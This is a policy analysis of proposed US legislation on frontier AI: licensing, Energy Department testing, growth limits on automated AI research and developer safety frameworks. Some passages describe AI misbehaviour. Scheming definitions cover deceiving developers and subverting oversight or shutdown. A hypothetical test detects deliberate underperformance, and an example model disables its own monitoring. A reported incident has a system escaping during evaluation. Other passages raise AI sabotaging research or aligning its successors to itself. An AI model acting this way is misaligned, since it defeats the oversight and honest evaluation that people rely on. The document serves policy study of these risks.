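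The FRONTIER Act would have the developer weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, and would let the government halt the deployment afterwards. Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the bill for the halting power but questioned whether the company should make the first decision. How much this matters depends on whether the harm is reversible. If a model on a company's servers starts helping people write malware, the company can withdraw it the same day, so a halting power may be enough. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a later halt cannot undo the company's decision to release them.

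Opponents answer that licensing protects the companies that already have a license. Large firms can pay for lawyers and evaluation teams, they know the regulators, and they may help write the tests. Critics noted in 2023 that the company calling for licensing was the market leader.

The cost of compliance is a smaller problem at these thresholds than it sounds. A training run of 10^26 operations, on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $140 million. Newer chips lower the price, but a developer that can afford the run can afford a few million dollars for an evaluation. Cost is a stronger objection to the 2023 outline, which had no threshold and would have required a license even for a small firm selling facial recognition.

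The Romney bill's sponsors included a statement that new rules should not "bar new entrants", but the bill's duties also apply to companies that only fine-tune models. A ten-person startup that adapted a large open-weight model for hospitals and sold the result would have to run the full evaluation and give notice, although it had spent perhaps only $50,000 on computing. The statement has no legal force, so it would not help the startup. An exemption for small modifications would help, provided it did not cover modifications that remove safeguards.

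### Open weights and free speech

Licensing would affect open-weight releases the most. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and add filters. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and remove its refusals with modest further training. A regulator who takes this seriously would have to assess an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards, and few very capable models would pass. Researchers and small companies that depend on open weights would then have to use older or foreign models.

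Supporters of licensing can accept most of these objections and still think it worthwhile, because a model that teaches people to make weapons should not be available for download. They can also point out that a license need not treat all open models alike. The tiers in the April 2024 framework would have let developers release low-risk models freely. The objection about foreign models is harder to answer. The Romney bill formally applies to any model that users in the United States can access, wherever its developer is, but a Commerce Department fine would do little to deter a laboratory in Hangzhou.

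The free speech objection is based on American courts' suspicion of rules that require permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system. The Court held that a state could require films to be submitted in advance only if the censor decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and faced prompt review by a judge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

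Whether model weights deserve the same protection is an open question. A government lawyer would argue that people don't read weights for their ideas, and that a license regulates what a model does, much as a license for a chemical plant does. A developer's lawyer would reply that a chatbot produces text, and that the evaluation in the Romney bill judges models by their "outputs" on particular subjects. If courts applied the *Freedman* rules, a license that an official could withhold indefinitely would be the most likely to be struck down, and a fixed deadline with a right to go to court would make a license much easier to defend. The Romney bill has the deadline, but the only appeal it expressly provides is to the Secretary.

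### Delay and the capacity of the agency

Ninety days is a long delay for an AI company, even though it is quick for a government review. If a developer releases a new model every six months, a three-month wait takes up half the time in which each model is its best. Users also get access later, including security teams that would have used the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. If foreign laboratories face no such wait, they gain three months with each release.

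How much the delay matters depends on how many models the government would hold up. The Romney bill might not delay any, while MONITOR would delay every covered model for at least as long as the assessment takes. A developer could shorten the wait by bringing in the assessors during training, so that most of their work was done by the time the model was finished. A well-designed license would reward developers for doing this.

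A license required only for release would also fail to cover internal use, including that of the prototype in the July 2026 OpenAI incident. Long waits for approval might even extend the period in which the most capable models run inside the companies without outside scrutiny. In its September letter, the coalition asked for examination before both internal and external deployment. If the concern is loss of control, the check is better placed before internal deployment.

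The most serious objection to licensing is that the government may not know how to do it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that favors private verifiers, argues that Congress should not simply fund CAISI to test models because "the tests don't exist yet". If so, a regulator would be granting or refusing licenses based on measurements that nobody trusts. The Romney bill gives its office a year to design an evaluation for five kinds of weapon, authorizes $50 million and allows the office to hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Fifty specialists would be a respectable team, but the office may struggle to hire them because AI companies pay far more than the government does.

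The FRONTIER Act requires no license, but it may have a worse version of the problem. Its under secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing and supervising verifiers, definitions of a substantial change to a model, and procedures for confidential incident reports. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, lists these duties.

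The objection that good tests don't exist yet can be partly answered. Only the government can do some tests well, because judging whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon takes people who know the classified details. The staff that the Romney bill would have borrowed from the nuclear security agency would have been useful for this. Waiting for good tests before creating the office could also take a long time, because tests tend to improve once somebody has to rely on them.

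An understaffed office would cause different problems under the two kinds of law. Under the Romney bill, which gives the regulator the power to forbid a release, it would open few reviews, and dangerous models would be released unexamined. Under a licensing law, applications would pile up and delay harmless models until companies' complaints pushed the regulator into approving applications with little review. Congress could limit the damage by making approval automatic after a deadline unless the regulator objects, but the law would then be close to the Romney bill with an added waiting period, which that bill should have included.

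## The Department of Energy testing program

The Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run a seven-year testing program for models above the bill's compute threshold. The department would use the results to advise Congress on what kind of law to pass. Starting government testing now and writing the permanent rules later is one way to proceed if nobody yet has good tests for dangerous models.

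### What developers would hand over

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate text requires developers to participate in the program and to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, any materials and information the program needs. The bill's examples are the system's code, training data, and weights, details of its training and architecture, and its "interface engine", which is probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model.

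Testers could use training data to check whether a model had learned from papers on making viruses more contagious. With the weights, they could measure how much retraining it takes to remove a model's refusals, which they can't do by asking the model questions.

The bill doesn't define participation. Presumably a developer would have to register and let the department test its model, but the bill sets no schedule for this. It also sets no deadline for the department to finish a test, and doesn't require the developer to wait for the results.

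### What the department would test

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program, which would offer "standardized and classified" testing. The tests would estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an adverse AI incident, which the bill defines broadly enough to include both sabotage and harm to the labor market.

The testers would have to try jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's safeguards) with techniques at least as good as those the department expects in the real world. They would also need red teams (groups that play the attacker) with expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". A few graduate students trying out prompts for a week would not meet this demanding standard, though people who know how a foreign intelligence service works might.

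Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind model evaluations". The bill doesn't specify who would be blind to what. Testers might not know whose model they were grading, which would guard against favoritism, or developers might not know the questions in advance, which would stop them from training a model on the answers. The outside experts doing classified assessments would need security clearances, which many university researchers don't have.

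Each participant would then receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the testers identified. The department would also develop recommended containment protocols and contingency plans, but developers would not have to adopt them. The bill only requires reports to the companies and recommendations to Congress, and the department would not have to publish the reports. However, in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Blumenthal promised that the program would also inform the public.

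One of the two definitions that determine much of what the testers would look for is "loss-of-control scenario," which covers seven kinds of behavior. In four, a system acts against its instructions or programming, breaks its operators' rules, goes beyond its intended scope or pursues goals other than those people intended. In two more, it changes its safety constraints without authorization or subverts oversight or shutdown. The seventh is a catch-all for other unpredictable behavior that is harmful to humanity, and is the only one that mentions harm. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" in the catch-all means the first six must be harmful too, though a tester would more likely take the list as written.

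The definition of "scheming behavior" covers deception of designers and operators but doesn't mention users, so a chatbot that lied to a customer about a refund would probably not count as scheming.

Scheming is also harder to test for, because a wrong answer may just be a mistake. A hypothetical test might give a model the same 200 chemistry questions twice, and mention the second time that a high score would delay its release. If the model got 160 right the first time and 90 the second, it probably gave wrong answers on purpose, since its knowledge had not changed. The tester would still have to rule out that the model had interpreted the remark as a request to do badly.

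### Participation instead of approval

Section 4 bars anyone from deploying an advanced system unless "that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires only participating in the program and handing over materials. The bill sets no passing standard, and no official decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Suppose Alder, the larger of the two invented companies, gives the department everything it asks for. The red team finds that Alder's new model can coach a beginner through making a nerve agent and that it disables its own monitoring in a fifth of trials. The department reports these findings to Alder. Alder could still release the model the next morning without breaking this law. The administration might try to stop the release with export controls or another existing power, but the bill would not give it a new one.

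Several press accounts wrongly described the program as requiring government approval before deployment. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a ban on deployment until a model meets "required safety criteria", and fines for operating without "government clearance". Section 4 contains neither criteria nor a clearance. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, also referred to "testing and approval". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* mentioned "pre-market approvals", though it correctly explained that deployment depends on whether the developer is complying.

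FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* came closer, but reported that the developer would have to show that its product complied, whereas the bill requires the developer itself to comply. Axios, which reported the story first, correctly said that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. "Complying with a testing program" turned into "passing the tests" as the story spread, which is an understandable mistake.

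In Raw Story's 2026 article *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" and said that Congress needed something to keep track of national security risks. His description fits the bill's text better than most of the coverage does.

Reason quoted a much harsher view from Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". This is wrong about the Secretary's formal powers but could be partly right in practice, because the bill doesn't limit how many requests the Secretary can make or for how long. A Secretary who wanted to hold up a model could keep asking for more material and treat each unanswered request as noncompliance. The developer could argue in court that a request was not "necessary to carry out the program",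 but because fines would accrue daily, it might prefer to delay the release. That would be worse for the developer than a license with published criteria. Congress could fix most of the problem by setting a deadline for requests.

Coyle (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical security rules. Coyle reads the bill as giving the department no regulatory authority as such, but thinks compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty amounts to regulation and would develop into active regulation.

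Supporters can defend the lack of a pass mark by arguing that, if the tests are new and nobody trusts them, the government should collect results for a few years before letting an official refuse a release because of them. But the government could then find a serious danger and have no power under the bill to act on it. By September 2026 some of the bill's supporters wanted stronger measures. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation had welcomed the bill a year earlier, in a statement published by MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, but the group signed the September letter asking for binding government standards.

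### The plan for a permanent regime

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and then update it every year. If the program took its full 90 days to start, the first version would be based on at most nine months of testing.

The plan, which would not bind Congress, would have to summarize the test results on weaponization, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and the automation of AI development. It would also have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office or agency the regime might need.

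Read literally, the bill obliges the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements of some kind even if the tests find very little. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's stated purpose of basing regulatory decisions on empirical testing.

Under the most controversial instruction, if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, the program would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Reason called this ominous. But the clause only requires options, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could take over a company. According to Biometric Update, the sponsors consider planning for extreme scenarios a strength of the bill, meaning they would rather have a bad option on paper than have to invent one during a crisis. Critics could reply that an official study of nationalization might frighten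 investors even if Congress never acted on it.

The bill also sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than the usual meaning of the word, which is a system far beyond human ability. Under the bill, a system would qualify if it could work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, match human performance on most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. The department might therefore have to start work on these options well before a system far beyond human ability was close to being built.

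The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The duties in section 4 have no end date, so the bill would still require developers to participate after the program ended. The duties would also apply from the day of enactment, although the program might not open for 90 days. Read literally, the bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered model in between. A court would probably avoid that reading, but Congress could prevent the problem by setting a later effective date.

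### The 2026 draft that took up the program

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made the program part of a much larger AI package, first in a December 2025 summary of her legislative plans and then in a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She released the draft on 18 March 2026, while running for governor and working with the White House on the text, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

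The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists 17 titles on subjects including children's safety, copyright and electricity prices near data centers. Title VI contains the Energy Department program, with the same duty to participate and the same condition on deployment.

Blackburn also became a cosponsor of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill that week. She chaired a subcommittee and sat on the Senate Commerce Committee, where the bill was pending. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her cosponsorship might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

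### Energy or Commerce

Blackburn's draft would also have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law, giving the government two testing bodies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objected that the draft never explained why the Energy Department should duplicate CAISI's work.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't explain its choice of the Department of Energy either, but the department has obvious advantages. It runs the national laboratories, which developed the atomic bomb and are still central to the American nuclear deterrent, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes. It therefore has classified facilities and nuclear weapons experts. Biometric Update also points to the department's supercomputers.

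The department also has some experience testing language models. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate language models and AI agents in power systems and industrial control equipment. This work is useful for protecting the electric grid, but it is very different from testing whether a model deceives its developer.

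CAISI's main advantage is that it already tests frontier models. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). It can also use the Energy Department's knowledge, because the group that does the testing draws on several agencies, including the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security Departments (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*).

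The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that CAISI has a base of expertise, but that no existing federal institution has the scale, flexibility and technical depth for the whole job. It proposes a new national AI laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department.

In arguing for CAISI, the Foundation for American Innovation also argues against compulsory testing. It says the creation of CAISI settled the matter in favor of voluntary agreements, and that Congress should not reopen it. Whether testing is compulsory is a separate question from which agency does it. Congress could make testing by CAISI compulsory, or let companies decline a test by the Energy Department. Under a voluntary system, the developer most in need of a test can refuse it. But companies may show CAISI unfinished models because it can't punish them,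 and compulsory powers could spoil that relationship. That concern is a reason to give the compulsory tests to a different agency.

Neither department is a neutral judge. The Trump administration is pushing the national laboratories to work with frontier AI companies, according to CSIS. A laboratory that relies on a company's models for its research may be reluctant to fail them. The Commerce Department is responsible for promoting American business.

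Most sponsors chose the Department of Commerce. The Romney bill, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act all put their regulator there, and the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* names CAISI, part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the heading of its first subtitle. The TEST AI Act, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*, would involve both departments by having Energy's national laboratories and NIST develop measurement standards together in a pilot testbed.

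Dividing the work among departments seems better than assigning it all to one. Nuclear and other classified weapons tests belong in the Energy Department's laboratories, but the physicists who maintain warheads have no special expertise in labor markets or civil liberties, which the Hawley-Blumenthal program would also have to study.

### Weights, money and breadth

The strongest practical objection is about handing model weights to the government. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a copy in government hands gives foreign spies another place to steal it from, and the Energy Department's record is not reassuring:

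- Intruders got into its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014.
- In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, Russian intelligence compromised business networks at the department and its nuclear security agency.
- In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

Supporters reply that the bill requires developers to provide weights only on request, so the department could test a model on the developer's own computers and never take a copy. They add that the department could keep any copy it did need on an isolated classified network, which is much harder to reach than a business network. These are good replies to the claim that the program must be unsafe, but the bill requires neither precaution, so a future Secretary could skip both.

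Coyle adds that the bill doesn't stop the department from sharing what it collects, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. Existing law limits some of this sharing. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, and federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without authorization. But a developer might still worry about another agency getting its training methods, and the sponsors could easily add a confidentiality clause.

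The bill authorizes no money for testing, though it would require a classified testing program with expert red teams within 90 days. The Foundation for American Innovation called the version in Blackburn's draft an unfunded mandate. Congress often funds new programs in a separate spending bill, so the program could still get money, but the department would have to start with whatever staff and funds it could spare. Because release doesn't depend on a test result, a shortage of testers wouldn't have to delay any models. But developers would release more of them untested, and the first plan for Congress would be based on limited evidence.

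The bill defines an incident broadly, which may help testers find something nobody expected. But if "healthy labor markets" are part of the program, the Secretary could also demand a company's forecasts of which jobs its model will replace, since these are arguably "necessary to carry out the program". A small staff could also spend its first year on questions that no laboratory test can answer. The bill would be better if it limited the tests to weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and loss of control, and left the economic questions to economists.

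Developers would have no standing duty to report adverse incidents. The Secretary could ask about an incident, but would first have to know about it. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, considers testing before deployment important but insufficient, and wants lawmakers to combine it with reporting of adverse events.

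## Government safety standards and limits on automated AI research

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, would let the government stop the release of a model it finds dangerous, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government would set safety standards that models must meet and place its own evaluators inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which no earlier frontier bill had tried to do.

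### Evaluators in the building

The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on private verification organizations to assess models. Under SAFE, government staff would run the tests. Some American regulators already work on site, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants. An evaluator based at Alder, the larger of the two invented companies, could test a model several times during training and watch how Alder's staff used it, which an outside tester who gets the finished model a few weeks before launch cannot do.

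Evaluators who work with a company's engineers every day may start to see things the company's way. To reduce this risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could set a similar limit if it had enough qualified evaluators to rotate.

The evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. Internal use often has no clear start date, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and researchers try them out long before anyone calls the model finished. Evaluators could not keep up if they had to test every copy, but if they tested only the finished model, staff could use a nearly finished copy for months without a government test.

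A required test before internal use might not have prevented the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The company was still testing the system when it escaped during an internal evaluation, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides (*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Government evaluators on site could at least have inspected the test environment before the evaluation began.

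The safety standards would define what counts as passing the tests. If evaluators found that Alder's model could help a beginner make a nerve agent, the model could fail, and the Secretary could keep it off the market. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three newest bills.

Leaving the standards to an agency makes sense, since a test that Congress wrote into law in 2026 would soon be out of date. In her office's announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". But agency discretion also makes it hard to predict how strict the law would be, because a new administration could replace standards that few models meet with ones that every model already meets.

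### Why AI that builds AI might need its own rule

A release standard applies to one model at a time and does not limit how soon the next one arrives. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Anthropic warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

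AI speeds up research far more when it takes over the last parts of the job that people still do than when it only writes most of the code. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project, and people spend the other half choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If AI makes only the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 percent as long as before, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI also makes everything else ten times faster, a year of progress takes about five weeks.

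In recursive self-improvement, AI models do research that produces better models, which then do better research. Progress may be slower than the models' research speed alone would imply, because experiments also need chips and even a very fast researcher has to wait for a training run to finish.

If AI research sped up tenfold, a 90-day review like the one in the Romney bill would be too slow. During the review, a company could make progress that would previously have taken about two and a half years, so the reviewing office would be deciding on an obsolete model.

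Another danger has less to do with speed. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that AI systems could become able to sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves. This may go unnoticed if nobody reads the code or checks the experiments.

### A limit on growth

The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

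CAISI would not have to use these powers, so the draft itself sets no growth limit. The word "specify" suggests that a company might propose its own bound. If so, the bound's effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject it as too loose. The sponsors' November announcement did not mention growth limits, although they are the most unusual part of the draft.

Representative Ro Khanna (D-Calif.) has planned a stricter bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, according to a CNBC report summarized in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). SAFE would instead let companies continue until CAISI imposed a limit.

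The AI Futures Project has suggested several ways to measure a limit. An agency could track capabilities with a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and include some private tests to make the score harder to game. It would also have to test companies' internal models, which may be well ahead of the public ones.

Inputs such as computing power are easier to count. In one of the group's examples, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They would have to publish the safety research, so a company that passed off capability work as safety work would reveal that work to its competitors.

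The group also proposes a minimum age for models that help with research. For example, a company could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would affect companies little if AI speeds up research only slightly, but much more if progress became very fast, which is when a limit matters most.

In a hypothetical case, CAISI tells the AI company Alder that no model it uses may score above 165 on a capability index before July, or above 170 before the following January. It also limits Alder to using 30 percent of its computing power for development. Alder's best model scores 160 at the start of the year. The company has been using 60 percent of its computing power for development, so it halves that share. In February, its AI agents find a training method that gets twice as much out of each chip, which returns Alder to its old pace without breaking the cap.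 In April, a new internal model scores 167, so Alder cannot use it until July.

The cap on inputs failed because it was based on the number of chips, regardless of how well Alder used them. The limit on capabilities worked, but only after the model existed and somebody could have stolen it. Alder could not have known the model's exact score before training. The AI Futures Project would combine the two approaches by limiting inputs and adjusting that limit based on measured capabilities. In this example, CAISI might have lowered the cap to 15 percent once it learned of the February discovery.

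Meaningful human oversight is harder to measure. Suppose four Alder researchers each spend 30 hours a week approving experiments that AI agents propose. They have 18 minutes for each proposal if the agents make 400 a week, but only 54 seconds if the agents make 8,000. A person still approves every experiment, but 54 seconds allows little meaningful oversight.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, but two of its recommendations could help define a standard. The first is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work. The second is that they should have robust tools to detect AI agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power. An evaluator could test this understanding by asking Alder's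 staff to explain a recent change to the training process without help from the AI.

### The employees' statement and the monitoring bill

Four months before the SAFE draft, employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It asks the US to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers argue that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

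In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces the letter and counts 1,224 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. By one rough count on the day of publication, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. The signers included an unusual number of senior people.

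The statement called for help building the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different views could sign. Dean Ball, the critic of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, who was by then working at OpenAI, signed and wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger and doubted that security measures or oversight would do much once recursive self-improvement was seriously under way.

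The SAFE draft goes further than the statement because it would give an agency the power to impose a limit. But it is a domestic bill, and the signers asked for an international effort.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) is a more modest proposal. George Whitesides (D-Calif.) and Pat Harrigan (R-N.C.) introduced it in August 2026, and Whitesides's office says it responds directly to the employees' statement. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists its status as introduced. CAISI would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own, and CAISI's pre-release tests would have to measure that ability directly.

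CAISI could also ask developers how much of their AI development work goes ahead without human review, and how they estimated it. This would be more informative than Anthropic's 80 percent figure, because a company where AI writes 80 percent of the code and engineers read all of it is in a very different position from one where nobody reads any of it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would not set any limits. Its requirements would apply through CAISI's voluntary testing agreements, so a developer could avoid the bill's questions by declining to sign one. Still, CAISI would need the kind of information the bill seeks to set a sensible growth limit, and Congress could pass the bill without first deciding whether there should be a limit.

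### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues consider time the biggest problem with the SAFE draft. The emergency halting power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029. Members of the AI Futures Project give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for when software engineering will be fully automated, so the growth limits could easily take effect after the change they are meant to slow. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also calls the threat from automated AI research time-sensitive.

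The delay is defensible for the standards, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write the standards before it could enforce them, and the emergency power would cover the worst cases in the meantime. It is harder to defend for the growth limits, which are meant to slow a company down before there is an emergency.

Congress could start the simplest measures earlier. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already impose a temporary pause with little setup time, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A pause is much less targeted than a growth limit, but requiring companies to report how they divide their computing power would also take little time to set up and would be far less disruptive than a pause.

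### Immature measurements

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on similar grounds, because its main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. The missing methods include metrics for recursive self-improvement. SAFE would have the same problem, and its growth limit would also need a scale on which equal steps mean roughly the same thing. If five points on an index represent a small improvement at one level and a dangerous one at another, a constant limit will be too strict or too loose.

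Companies would also have a reason to manipulate the measurements, for example by training a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably catch this by training the model further on such tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and by having automated auditors review the company's research. A developer could also get around a cap on computing power by paying another firm to generate training data, so the rule would have to cover purchased data too.

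Limits on inputs are the best answer to the measurement problem because an auditor can count chips without an agreed definition of intelligence. Better verification tools would help, and the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends that CAISI and the industry develop them together, including a fully verifiable data center. But an auditor would still have to judge whether a job on those chips was research or work for a customer, which would be difficult if a large customer was training its own AI models.

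### Developers abroad

CAISI could not send evaluators into Chinese laboratories or limit how fast their models improve. Opponents can argue that a growth limit would therefore slow only the companies the United States can inspect, allowing China to take the lead.

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has some time to spare. It puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods. Slower progress would also give American companies time to improve their security, which would make it harder for China to steal what they built. If China got too close, the government could lift the limit.

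These estimates are rough and come from a group that favors pacing. Even if they are right, they imply that a purely American limit could gain at most about a year. A year could be very valuable if companies used it for safety and security, but CAISI would have to choose carefully when to use it and would need to know how fast Chinese laboratories were moving. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing in other countries without their cooperation, which would help with both a domestic limit and any later agreement.

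## Published safety frameworks and incident reports

Under the SAFE draft, a government agency would write the safety rules, while the FRONTIER Act would leave most of them to the companies. Each large developer would write and publish its own safety framework, and would then be legally required to follow it.

American seafood processors already write their own safety plans. Each plan identifies the hazards in the processor's plant and sets limits, such as a maximum storage temperature. FDA inspectors can object if the plan is inadequate. This approach suits industries where companies know their own processes much better than the government does, as AI developers do, but it depends on whether somebody can reject a bad plan.

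### What a framework must contain

Under section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have a year from enactment, or 90 days from the date it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for all its frontier models. The framework would have to explain how the developer does the following:

- sets risk thresholds (the points at which it treats a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic) and tests each model against them
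- uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally
- has a third party assess the risk of crossing a threshold and the effectiveness of the safeguards
- protects unpublished model weights from theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure, through its internal governance, that staff follow the framework
- draws on widely accepted practices and keeps the framework up to date

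Suppose Alder, the larger of the two invented companies, writes that a model is high-risk if more than 10 percent of beginners can produce a workable plan for a nerve agent with its help. Alder also promises not to release a high-risk model until its safeguards block 99 percent of a standard set of dangerous requests. With the next model's help, 14 percent of beginners produce a workable plan, and the safeguards block 97 percent of the requests. Releasing that model would break federal law, even though no official chose either threshold.

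Alder could change the numbers in its framework. It would have to review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. Alder would probably have to publish a looser version before relying on it, because the bill ties compliance to the published framework, but the justification could appear after the model had been on sale for four weeks.

### Whether a weak framework would be enough

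Alder could also have set the threshold at 50 percent from the start. The same model would then pass without special safeguards, and Alder would fully comply with its own framework. The duty to comply gives companies a reason to make weak commitments, because strict promises carry more legal risk than vague ones.

Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The requirements would have to cover every item listed in section 4. This is firmer than the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have authorized Commerce to set "minimum quality standards", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, the minimum requirements would be due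 by 28 December and the first frameworks by 1 July 2028.

How much this would help depends on what a minimum requirement can cover. On a narrow reading, the Under Secretary could specify only the topics a framework must discuss. A rule might require a numerical threshold for chemical weapons and a description of the test, and Alder's 50 percent threshold would satisfy it. On a broad reading, the Under Secretary could prohibit any threshold above, say, 10 percent.

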